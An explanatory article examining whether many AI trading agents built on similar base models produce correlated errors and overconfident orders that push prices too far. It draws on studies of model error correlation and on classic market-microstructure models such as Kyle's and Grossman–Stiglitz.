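# Correlated overconfidence when many similar AI agents trade in the same market

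## What is the worry, and what must one know about markets to judge it?

Correlated overconfidence is a market risk that arises when many traders draw the same conclusion from the same information, each believes the others have missed it, and all of them trade on it more heavily than the evidence justifies. Economists described versions of it among human fund managers years ago. The worry now extends to AI trading agents, which are programs that use a trained AI model, called the base model, to read market information and place orders with little or no human approval of each one. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports that thousands of these agents already trade with their users' money. Any number of agents can run on the same base model at once.

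Suppose that a thousand agents run on one base model. A company whose share trades at $100 publishes its quarterly earnings in the evening. All thousand agents read the report and estimate that the share is worth $105. No agent has any information about the other 999, so each sizes its order as if it had found something other traders had missed. In the morning, a thousand buy orders arrive together and push the price to $108, which is more than the report supports. Over the next few days the price falls back towards $105, and the agents that bought at $107 lose money even though their estimate was correct.

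### What an agent does between reading and ordering

The program around the model is fairly simple. In Wang's description, at each decision time it collects prices, indicators and news into a prompt (the text the model receives), gets the model's decisions on what to buy and sell, and sends the resulting orders to a broker or a simulator. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides the work into perception, memory, reasoning and execution. Memory is a store of past events and trades that the program can look up. Execution covers practical matters such as splitting large orders and allowing for fees.

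The agents that Wang tested made decisions once every five trading days, after the market closed. The prompt described the state of the market, then the agent's own portfolio, then 56 large US stocks, each with its recent returns, its trading volume relative to normal and up to three headlines from the previous 72 hours. The model answered with a list of orders, and the simulator filled them at the next morning's opening price.

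Such a prompt doesn't include the number of other agents that have read the same headlines and reached the same view. Prices and volumes give some indication of what other traders are doing, but the model would have to infer the rest. In the simulated market in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), 15 agents trade over 25 rounds, also without being told the others' identities, the models they run on, or their reasoning.

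When we say that an agent "believes" its conclusion is private, we mean that it places the order that would make sense if nobody else had reached that conclusion.

### How orders become a price

On most stock exchanges, orders meet in an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. The best bid is the highest price currently offered by a buyer, and the best ask is the lowest price at which someone offers to sell. *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) gives the standard terms for the gap between these prices, the spread, and for their average, the mid-price. A trader who wants to buy at once takes the shares on offer at the best ask, then those at each higher price in turn until the order is complete.

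Suppose the order book holds 2,000 shares for sale at $100.02, 3,000 at $100.05 and 5,000 at $100.10. An agent that buys 100 shares pays $100.02 each and leaves the best ask unchanged. If a thousand agents each try to buy 100 shares, they want 100,000 in total, ten times what the book holds, and the price has to rise until new sellers come forward. Price impact is how far an order moves the price. A market is liquid, or deep, when even large orders have little impact, and thin when small ones have a lot.

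The number of agents matters much less here than their agreement. If each of the thousand tossed a coin to decide whether to buy or sell its 100 shares, most of the orders would cancel, and the imbalance would typically be around 3,000 shares. When all of them buy, it is 100,000. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, build this into their simulated market with about the simplest rule possible:

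new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of agents

The factor δ is larger in a thin market than in a deep one. With the figures above, the price moves by 100δ if the agents agree and by about 3δ if they toss coins.

Many of the offers in the book come from market makers, traders who stand ready both to buy and to sell. A market maker buys at the bid and sells at the ask, hoping to keep the spread, but risks losing money to customers who know more. *Liquidity and Impact in Fair Markets* (2015) calculates that, on an average trade, the market maker earns half the spread minus the amount by which the incoming order shifts the mid-price. If buyers tend to be right, the price rises just after the market maker sells to them, and the loss can cancel out the half-spread.

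Market makers therefore treat orders as evidence. Two 1985 models, one by Albert Kyle and one by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom, made this the textbook account. *Empirical Study of Market Impact Conditional on Order-Flow Imbalance* (2020) summarises it as the view that orders move prices because those who fill them fear that the other side is better informed. A rival school holds that orders move prices mechanically, regardless of what the traders know. If the textbook account is right, the thousand agents' orders, which come from a thousand accounts, look like the judgement of a thousand informed people. A market maker who does not know that they all rest on one reading of one report may raise the price too far, for the same reason that the agents bought too much.

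### Why only what the price lacks is worth anything

A share's fundamental value is what it is worth given the income it will pay. Someone who knows that this value is $105 and buys at $100 stands to gain $5, but they would gain nothing by buying at $105. Traders use the word "edge" for the expected profit from knowing something that the price does not yet reflect. The purest source of an edge is a private signal, which is information about an asset's value that only one trader has.

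Traders who act on better information gradually lose the advantage it gives them. Their buying raises the price, and other traders notice the rise, guess at the reason, adjust their own estimates and trade in turn. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes this process as continuing until the price reflects everything the traders collectively knew, and treats how well AI agents can infer the reasons for price changes as an open question.

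Prices can adjust to company news quickly. Wang tested a simple rule on 2026 data: buy a stock for a day after a headline reports that the company beat expectations or raised its outlook, and bet on a fall after a miss or a cut. When the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date, so that it could "buy" at the 16:00 close on news published at 16:05, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. With the true publication times, and trades from the next opening, it lost 0.067%. The difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the close, because the price had already moved by the time anyone using the rule could act on them. Wang also found that ten heavily covered stocks moved 0.40% further than the market, in the direction of the news, in the first hour after earnings and outlook news. A trader who took a position in that direction at the end of the hour and held it until the next day's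 close made another 0.41% on average after costs, but the results varied so much across 143 events that the true figure could easily be zero. Reading news promptly may therefore give traders an edge, but these data give little reason to count on it.

A trading strategy's advantage also fades over years as more people learn to use it. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a strategy that trades on machine readings of news articles. Its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 in the years after 2018, when suitable text-reading models became widely available. The researchers who built the strategy attribute the decline to other asset managers using the same kind of models. The timing is consistent with that explanation but does not rule out other causes.

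An earnings report is common knowledge: everyone has it, everyone knows that everyone has it, and so on. The thousand agents all draw the same conclusion from it, but none knows that the others have. Human arbitrageurs, professionals who buy what looks too cheap and sell what looks too dear, have the same problem. Stein (2009) argued in *Presidential Address* that for a wide range of strategies, an arbitrageur cannot know how many others are entering the trade at the same moment. Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang (2025) retell one of his examples in *Trading in Crowded Markets*. In 2001 and 2002 the index company MSCI changed the weights of the stocks in its indices. Arbitrageurs bought the stocks whose weights were going up, because funds that track the indices would have to buy them later. So many did this that prices overreacted, and the arbitrageurs did not make the gains they expected.

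### Three different mistakes

A trader can be too confident in several ways, and can make one of these errors without the others. Suppose that before the report, the best estimate of the share's value is $100, with a typical error of $4. The agent's reading of the report suggests $110, also with a typical error of $4. Because the two estimates are equally reliable, the right estimate is halfway between them, at $105.

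The plainest mistake is to overrate the signal's accuracy. An agent that treats its reading as good to within $2 gives it four times the weight of the old guess and arrives at $108. Psychologists call this overprecision. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish it from overestimating one's own performance and from wrongly ranking oneself above others. They report that when people give a range they are 90% sure contains the right answer, it does so less than half the time. Finance usually uses a narrower definition. In *Investor Psychology and Security Market Under- and Overreactions*, Daniel, Hirshleifer and Subrahmanyam define an overconfident investor as one who overrates private signals but judges public ones correctly, and in their model the price overreacts to the private ones. An investor's own analysis of published figures can count as private in this sense.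 They add in a footnote that investors who use the same sources and interpret them in similar ways will make correlated errors. For simplicity, their model assumes the errors are identical, as does the thousand-agent case.

An agent can also misjudge the competition by failing to see that others hold the same signal. Suppose it correctly estimates a value of $105 and expects to buy near $100. If the other agents' orders arrive in the same minute and it pays $104.50, its expected gain falls from five dollars to fifty cents. Kyle and colleagues model traders who underestimate how many others share their information. Such traders take larger positions than they otherwise would and earn less than they expect, because the price already reflects more of their information than they realize. Overconfidence means believing that one's signal is more accurate or less widely shared than it is, so the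 term covers both this error and the previous one.

Overrating one's own information and ignoring other people's can nevertheless affect a market differently. In *Financial Markets where Traders Neglect the Informational Content of Prices*, Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos study traders who ignore what the price reveals about other people's information. In their model, each trader trades more as the market grows, whereas natural forms of overrated accuracy imply that trading per person falls towards zero. Prices in the model also respond less to private signals than they would if all traders were fully rational. Ignoring others' information therefore does not by itself guarantee that the price overshoots.

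Counting the same evidence twice is called correlation neglect. If two news articles rewrite one company statement and the agent treats them as two independent readings of $110, its estimate rises from $105 to about $106.70. A third article raises it to $107.50, although the agent has learned nothing new. Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested people on a simplified version of this problem. Four computers produced estimates of an unknown number, in one round 12, 9, 10 and 0. Participants saw the 12 directly, but an intermediary averaged each of the other three with the 12 before reporting it, so participants saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew about the averaging and could undo it to get the best estimate, 7.75, whereas taking the reports at face value gives 9.875. A considerable fraction of people treated the reports as roughly independent. When participants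 traded an asset worth the unknown number, prices were too high in the rounds where double counting inflated the estimate and too low where it deflated it.

These mistakes can reinforce one another. In Enke and Zimmermann's framework, anyone who counts a source twice also overestimates the precision of the result. Agents can double-count a source through the price. If other agents' buying on a report raises the share from $100 to $104, an agent that has already used that report and treats the rise as fresh good news has counted the report twice.

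### The worry as a chain

Put together, the argument has four links.

1. Agents that read the same material reach similar conclusions.
2. Each agent takes its conclusion for private.
3. Each agent therefore trades more than the evidence justifies.
4. The combined orders move the price further than the evidence warrants.

This differs from collusion, in which traders coordinate for joint profit, because the agents in the chain need no contact with one another and lose money by acting alike. It also differs from herding, in which traders set aside their own signals to follow what others have done.

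Each of these steps can fail even if the others hold. Copies of a model may not act alike, because language models choose their answers partly by chance, so the same agent can trade differently on the same days. In Wang's tests, pairs of runs that used the same model over the same period but different random seeds had returns that differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points. The tests hid companies' names behind aliases, and the seed set which aliases were used. But returns are a crude measure of how similarly agents trade, and the five models that traded actively had a clear preference in common. Each was more likely to buy a stock after good news about earnings or the company's outlook than after good news of other kinds, by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.8.

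The second link fails if the model takes into account that a published report has other readers, and a builder could add a reminder of this to the prompt. Whether the third link holds depends partly on rules unrelated to the agent's beliefs. A very overconfident agent can still place a small order because its instructions require one. When Wang added one line to the prompt of a GPT-based agent, asking for 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets, the share of its money in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points.

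As for the last link, agreement is harmless, even useful, when the shared view is right and the orders stop in time. In simulations by Ross and colleagues, agents with an accurate indication of fundamental value brought the price closer to that value, and having more of these agents brought it closer still. Other traders may also sell once the price passes $105, if they have the money and are willing to take the risk. And a thousand small accounts buying a very large company's shares may have too little money to affect the price.

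## How alike are the judgements of AI models, and of copies of one model?

If a thousand agents misjudged a share in unrelated ways, some would value it too high and others too low, and most of their errors would cancel. How much cancels depends on the error correlation, ρ (rho), which measures how closely two agents' mistakes match, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they are always the same.

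### What correlation does to a crowd

Suppose that each of N agents makes an error with variance σ², the square of its typical size, and that every pair of agents has the same error correlation. The variance of the sum then contains N terms of σ², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

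The term with N in it shrinks as agents join. The other term, ρσ², stays the same, and Ross and colleagues call it the floor. In the earlier example the typical error is $4, so σ² is 16. If the agents' errors are unrelated, the average of a thousand agents is typically wrong by about 13 cents. If ρ is 0.70, the average of ten agents is typically wrong by $3.42, and the average of a thousand is still typically wrong by $3.35.

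The same result can be put as an effective number of independent agents, meaning how many agents with unrelated errors would have an equally accurate average:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Error correlation | 10 agents count as | 1,000 agents count as | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

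A similar limit can apply to yes-or-no decisions. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that when all pairs of models are equally correlated, adding models does not necessarily reduce the chance of a wrong joint answer to zero.

The effective number measures how much the agents collectively know, not how much they can buy. At a correlation of 0.70, a thousand agents know about as much as 1.4 independent ones, but they still send a thousand orders.

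Both formulas deal with agents' errors, which are hard to infer from how often the agents agree. Two agents that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions must agree on at least 80% of them, even if they share no errors. Agreement on a correct value, like the $105 in the earlier example, does harm only if the agents trade too heavily on it. A shared error is worse, because even cautious agents will then push the price to a wrong value.

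### Why copies differ at all

Copies of one language model can give different answers because the model writes by repeatedly drawing the next piece of text at random from a list of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely pieces. Copies also differ because builders write different prompts, each agent's memory holds its own past trades, and clients differ in their wealth and aims.

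Asking the same model again mostly produces the same mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of some quantity. The study splits each error into a part that a model repeats every time it answers the question and a part that changes from one answer to the next. The changing parts were unrelated, as expected from chance, but they were small, so the errors in two answers from one model had a correlation of 0.91.

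Giving copies of a model different clients' data may not make their judgements differ much either. *One Size Fits None* (2026) examined the portfolios that language models recommended to clients of different ages, incomes and investment horizons. In most models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight in predicting the recommendation, and income accounted for very little. These models will give much the same advice to two people who describe themselves as cautious, even if one earns far more. GPT-5.4 used the client's details more evenly.

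*Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* gave its 15 simulated traders different mandates, such as preserving capital or earning a steady income, and different amounts of cash and shares. When all 15 ran on the Mistral model and a company announced that it would issue new shares, every order was to buy, in every run. When all 15 ran on Qwen, every order after the same announcement was to sell. When the traders were split evenly among three models, the orders all went one way in only four of 30 runs. Traders could choose not to trade, so one-sided orders don't mean that all 15 held the same opinion. Still, when all the traders used the same model, the choice of model determined the direction of trade, despite their different mandates and wealth.

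### Ten copies in a prediction market

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much this similarity harms a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay out if a particular answer proves correct. The price of a share serves as an estimate of that answer's probability. The researchers set up markets of ten agents, all running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Each agent began with $100 and carried its winnings and losses across 50 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Each question had three rounds, in which the agents took turns in random order. On its turn, an agent saw the current price, then chose an answer and stated its confidence. A fixed rule placed a bet only if the confidence was higher than the price, and bet more when the gap was larger.

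The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. On many questions all ten were right or all ten were wrong, which would rarely happen if their errors were unrelated. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, while a single agent answering alone was right 70.2% of the time. That difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that having ten traders helped. Begin and colleagues also found no benefit from adding agents when they varied the number from 5 to 40. Accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6%, and the equivalent number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.41 and 1.48.

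A separate test, without a market, used four small models from different developers. Copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Pairs of different models averaged 0.40. At that correlation, ten agents are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

The agents nearly always stated a confidence of 90% to 100%, whatever their accuracy. Since the rule set larger bets for higher confidence, they bet heavily on answers that were wrong about 30% of the time.

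Begin and colleagues then tried to make the agents less alike. Raising the temperature of every agent from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and barely affected accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 61.9%, so much of the new variety was probably just noise. In all-honest markets they compared more deliberate kinds of variety with ten identical agents, whose correlation in those runs was 0.60:

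- Giving the agents a spread of temperatures lowered the correlation to 0.45, and accuracy fell from 70.4% to 66.0%.
- Giving each agent its own role, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2%, too close to the original figure to count as an improvement.
- Mixing Llama with Qwen brought it down to 0.40.

Roles seem the easiest of these to set up, since they need only a different prompt for each agent. But even with the mixture of models, ten agents provided about as much information as two.

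These figures may overstate the similarity of real trading agents. The questions come from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and language models learn many of these from the same texts. Each question had only two options, so any two agents that were wrong gave the same wrong answer, whereas one bad estimate of a share's value can be too high and another too low. Most of the models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), though one comparison went up to 70 billion.

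### Preference training

In that larger comparison, Begin and colleagues looked for the cause of the similarity. Developers usually train a model on a huge body of text, then on examples of good answers, and then on preferences. In preference training, they collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark the better one, and adjust the model to make it more likely to produce that answer. The researchers looked at Tulu 3, a family of models from the research institute AllenAI, which has published versions from before and after this step. Preference training raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 among copies of the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 0.47 to 0.75 among copies of the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%.

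A pair of models from Princeton showed an even bigger increase, from 0.18 to 0.64, but the earlier version was right only 54.3% of the time. A model that is close to guessing makes nearly random errors, so its copies are bound to look independent. The Tulu results are therefore better evidence.

Begin and colleagues' explanation is that preference training concentrates probability on a few favoured answers, so separate draws from the model tend to give the same one. This is plausible, and it fits the temperature results, since a low temperature also makes a model's answers more predictable. But the before-and-after tests compare only copies of one model. They show that preference training makes a model more consistent with itself, not that it makes rival developers' models more alike. Ross and colleagues suggest that it might do that too, but did not test it.

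### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The similarity of copies would matter little if every builder chose a different model, but different models also often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of different models. It uses answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and measures how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On the leaderboard run by the AI platform Hugging Face, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

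Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. This task is closer to valuing a share, because a rating can be too high or too low. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their differences from the human ratings was about 0.65.

Models were more alike when they shared a developer or an architecture, the underlying design of the network. On the Hugging Face data, a shared architecture added 7.6 percentage points to the rate of matching wrong answers, and a shared developer added 6.6. More accurate models also matched more often. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average ones, while a shared developer added only 2.2. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy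 added about 5 points. Choosing models from different developers does not always prevent shared errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong.

Models can also make the same errors, though, simply because some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are more tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that raw agreement has to be judged against how often models in general choose each wrong option. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reworked earlier comparisons to adjust for the difficulty of each question, and much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared. Kim and colleagues had acknowledged this weakness in their own measure.

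The reason agents are wrong together does not affect a share's price, since their orders arrive together either way, but it matters for deciding whether AI agents are a new danger. A misleading headline may also fool human traders, in which case replacing them with AI agents would change little.

A fair comparison with people is hard to find. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro compares with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. But he calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, which raises the correlation. If half of the events happened and two forecasters chose probabilities at random, independently of the events and each other, with a standard deviation of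 0.25, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.8. The human figures also come from different questions, so the gap between 0.77 and 0.3 is not a reliable measure of the difference between models and people.

Strong models differ in the errors they make. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) looked for the combination of models that forecasts best. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but it was the hardest model to replace in the combination because its errors had the least in common with the other models' errors.

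### Judgements about trades and share prices

Ross and colleagues ran a test closer to trading than general-knowledge questions are. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and fundamental value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts, and averaged five answers per model and scenario. Any competent trader should respond similarly to the gap between price and value, so they fitted a straight line to each model's response to that gap, subtracted it, and correlated what was left.

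The models' leftovers were clearly correlated. A single model's leftover had a variance of 0.021, and the variance of the average leftover in a very large group was still 0.010. That implies a correlation of about 0.48, so even a very large group of such models would be equivalent to roughly two independent ones. The correlation was higher between models that scored better on general tests unrelated to finance. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference.

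The link between capability and similarity is less certain than its reported significance suggests. The standard test assumes that the 21 pairs are independent, but they come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model shifts six of the data points. If the link is real, the strongest models of late 2026 should be more alike than those in the panel, but seven models are weak evidence for that prediction.

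The leftovers are also not necessarily mistakes, because a model may have good reason to react to a trend or an analyst's opinion. If all the models stop increasing their orders once the mispricing is very large, a straight line will fit them all badly in the same way and make them look more alike. Averaging five answers also removes some of the chance variation, so correlations between single orders would be lower than these figures.

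Some similarity comes from the agents' circumstances rather than their models. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, for example, agents start with the same cash and shares, so they run out of one or the other at about the same time. Ross and colleagues separate the two sources of similarity in their theory, and point out that mixing models reduces only the part that comes from the models.

McClellan (2025), in *AI and Financial Fragility*, asked eight models from the United States, Canada, France and China to predict the prices of nine companies' shares and two index funds, from a day to a year ahead. Five of the models had typical correlations close to 1 with the others. The least similar pair, Claude and Mistral, averaged 0.27. The high correlations are weak evidence of shared judgement, because every prompt gave the share's previous price, and models that predict something close to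 that price will agree even if they would assess the company differently. Agreement was strongest for predictions one day ahead, when staying close to the previous price makes the most sense. McClellan did not check the predictions against actual prices, so the results don't show whether the models shared any errors.

The best evidence that models disagree comes from a study of real news headlines, *When Machines Disagree* (Cheng, Hu and Li, 2026). It asked models from six providers whether each of 133,867 headlines about US companies was good, bad or "unknown" for the share price. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four models judged the news good for the next day's share price and two judged it bad. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the chance variation in answers. Models that disagreed also tended to give different reasons,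 and each provider's model differed consistently from the others in how it interpreted certain topics, such as technology or management.

The six models disagreed more about a headline's effect over the next week than over the next day. Cheng and colleagues score bad as 1, unknown as 2 and good as 3, and take the standard deviation across the models. For the next day it averaged 0.30, which is less than the 0.41 that results when five models answer "good" and one answers "unknown", so the models disagreed little on a typical headline. For the next week it averaged 0.71, which is more than an even split between "good" and "unknown" would give. Agents that trade on the morning after the news are therefore more likely to agree than agents that trade on the outlook for the week.

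Similar opinions lead to similar orders only if the agents decide to trade, and that can depend on how the news is worded. In one experiment in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, a company announced layoffs. Copies of one model, Mistral, made up a third of the traders. They placed 17.5% of the orders when the announcement gave only the facts and 57.4% when it also explained them, although the mix of models in the market was the same.

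## What happens to prices and profits when many traders hold the same signal?

If a thousand agents decide that a $100 share is worth $105 and all try to buy it, someone has to sell to them. How far the price moves and who profits depend largely on what the sellers understand about the buyers.

### Why anyone takes the other side

A seller who considers why others want to buy might refuse to trade. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* that, under certain conditions, new private information leads to no trade. The traders must start with no other reason to trade, such as a need for cash or insurance. They must not be risk-seeking, and they must agree on how to interpret evidence. It must also be common knowledge that everyone accepts the deal. An offer to buy is then evidence that the buyer has good news, so the share's owner has no reason to sell.

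The paper's example is a bet, adapted here to a share. Ann wins a dollar from Bob if the share rises tomorrow and pays him a dollar if it falls. A clue numbered from 1 to 5 helps predict the outcome, but each of them sees it only roughly. Ann can tell whether it is "1 or 2", "3 or 4", or 5. Bob can tell whether it is 1, "2 or 3", or "4 or 5". Today the clue is 3. Ann sees "3 or 4", which makes a rise twice as likely as a fall, while Bob sees "2 or 3", which makes a fall twice as likely as a rise, so both want to bet. If Ann considers whether Bob would accept, she finds that he would whether the clue is 3 or 4, so she learns nothing from his acceptance and still bets.

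Ann has to reason from the ends of the scale to see the problem. Clue 1 strongly favours a rise, and Bob would recognise it and refuse. So if Ann sees "1 or 2" and Bob accepts, the clue must be 2, which favours a fall, and she should refuse. By the same argument from the other end, Bob should refuse when he sees "4 or 5". Bob will therefore bet only when he sees "2 or 3". If he accepts when Ann has seen "3 or 4", she can infer that the clue is 3. A rise and a fall are then equally likely, so anyone even slightly risk-averse would decline. An AI agent prompted to consider the other side's view could easily take Ann's first step, stop there and make the bet.

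People do trade on information, and Milgrom and Stokey end by asking why anyone would gather it if they could not profit from it. Grossman and Stiglitz's answer, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), is that prices must always leave some of it out. In their model, traders can pay to learn something about a share or just learn what they can from its price. Nobody would pay if the price revealed everything, but if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing and someone would gain by paying. The market can settle between these extremes, with the price revealing some of the information, only because random changes in the supply of shares also move the price.

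As more traders pay, each gains less, partly because the price gives away more of what they know and partly because fewer uninformed traders remain to profit from. Traders stop joining when the two groups are equally well off, and at that point

uncertainty of those who see only the price / uncertainty of those who paid = e^(2ac)

where uncertainty means the variance of the share's return and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.01, people who look only at the price face about 2% more variance than people who did the research. A language model reads an earnings report for very little money, so c is small, and the formula then leaves little edge in the report even if every trader is perfectly rational.

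### From one informed trader to a thousand

Kyle (1985, *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*) worked out how much one informed trader buys and how much of that trader's information reaches the price. The trader knows the share's value and cares only about average profit. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers see the total of all orders but not who placed them, and competition forces them to set the price at their best estimate of the value given that total. The noise traders' orders hide the informed trader's order, and their losses pay for the informed trader's profits.

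The same steps work for N traders who all see the same news. Call the surprise s, meaning the true value minus the old price, and let σv be its typical size. Let σu be the typical size of the noise traders' net order. The market maker moves the price by λ for every share in the total. If each of the other traders buys βs shares, a trader who buys x shares expects a profit of

x × [s − λ(x + (N − 1)βs)]

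The x inside the brackets is there because the trader's own order raises the price it pays. The best x also has to equal βs, since all the traders are in the same position, and this gives β = 1/(λ(N + 1)). For the market maker, the best estimate of s per share ordered is

λ = Nβσv² / (N²β²σv² + σu²)

Solving the two equations together gives:

- each trader's order per dollar of surprise: σu / (√N σv)
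- the price response per share: λ = √N σv / ((N + 1)σu)
- the part of the surprise that reaches the price, on average: N / (N + 1)
- the traders' combined expected profit: √N σvσu / (N + 1)

With N = 1, these are Kyle's results. The lone trader buys σu/σv shares per dollar of surprise, the price reflects half of the surprise, and the expected profit is 0.50σvσu. The traders' combined expected profit falls to 0.29σvσu with ten traders and 0.10σvσu with a hundred.

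Suppose that σv is $5, σu is 10,000 shares, and the news makes the $100 share worth $105. Leaving out the random effect of the noise traders' orders, the results are:

| Traders | Each buys (shares) | Together they buy | Price rises to | Each earns | Together they earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | $102.50 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 10 | 3,162 | 31,623 | $104.55 | $1,437 | $14,374 |
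| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | $104.95 | $49.50 | $4,950 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 316,228 | just under $105 | $1.58 | $1,580 |

As more traders join, each places a smaller order, but their combined order still grows, and the price gets closer to $105 without passing it. With a thousand traders, competition removes nearly all of the profit. If running an agent cost a dollar per report, about 1,350 agents could break even on news of this size, and if it cost ten cents, about 6,300 could. This follows Grossman and Stiglitz's logic that cheaper information brings in more traders until the profit just covers the cost.

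So a shared signal makes the price in this market more accurate if everyone knows how many traders share it. Sharing a signal does not by itself push the price too far.

### Racing and waiting

Traders usually have more than one chance to buy. In Kyle's model with many rounds of trading in a day, the lone trader spreads out its purchases because buying heavily early would reveal the news and raise the price in later rounds. The price incorporates the news at a steady rate and fully reflects it by the close.

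Rivals with the same signal cannot be this patient, because any trader who holds back in the first round finds that the others have already raised the price. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, showed that such traders reveal most of their common information very rapidly, and that as the time between rounds shrinks towards zero, they reveal all of it at once. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information*, also found that risk-averse traders use their information quickly even when they have no rivals, because waiting exposes them to uncertainty about the later price.

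Traders with different base models or different data share only part of their signal, and they may behave quite differently from traders who share all of it. *Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others* (Foster and Viswanathan, 1996) studies traders who learn about one another's signals from the flow of orders. Suppose one trader's signal is $110 and the other's is $106. After some rounds, the market maker has more or less worked out the average, $108. The traders' remaining private information then points in opposite directions, because one is above the average and the other below it. An aggressive order now reveals more to the rival than to the market maker, because the rival can subtract its own orders and signal. *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) describes the result as a waiting game, in which each trader tries to get the other to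 reveal its information first. In Foster and Viswanathan's simulations, prices revealed less when the signals had less in common.

Vives also cites a continuous-time version of the model, by Back, Cao and Willard, in which the price after a certain date is less accurate with several competing informed traders than it would be with only one.

Prices also depend on whether the holder of information trades on it or sells it. *Information Sales and Insider Trading with Long-lived Information* (Cespa, 2006) compares an insider who trades on news with an analyst who sells it to traders over time. The analyst competes with her own later sales and so gives up some control over the flow of information, which makes the market deeper and prices more informative. A company that rents out one base model to many traders is in a somewhat similar position, although it sells the ability to read news and does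 not choose which news its customers read.

### When each trader thinks it is alone

All of these traders know how many rivals they have. Suppose instead that ten traders in the one-round market see the same surprise, and each believes that nobody else has seen it. Each then places the lone trader's order of σu/σv shares per dollar of surprise, about three times what it would buy if it allowed for the other nine.

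If the market maker also believes there is only one informed trader, λ is σv/(2σu), and the price moves by N/2 times the surprise. With two traders, the price lands on the true value and neither makes a profit. With three or more, it overshoots. If there are ten, for example, a $1 surprise moves the price by $5, and all ten lose $4 a share.

The result is very different if the market maker knows that there are ten traders and that each trades as if it were alone. The market maker can then infer the news quite accurately from the order total, because the ten oversized orders are large relative to the noise. The price moves by N²/(N² + 1) times the surprise, or $0.99 for a $1 surprise. Each trader still makes a small profit, about a third of what it would earn by allowing for the others.

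To set the price correctly, the market maker must know how the traders size their orders as well as how many traders there are. If it knows there are ten but wrongly assumes that they have cut their orders to allow for one another, it mistakes the oversized total for a sign of bigger news, and the price moves by $2.87.

| Ten traders buy as if | The market maker assumes | Price move after a $1 surprise | Each gains per share |
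|---|---|---|---|
| each had nine rivals | the truth | $0.91 | $0.09 |
| each were alone | the truth | $0.99 | $0.01 |
| each were alone | ten traders who allow for their rivals | $2.87 | −$1.87 |
| each were alone | one informed trader | $5.00 | −$4.00 |

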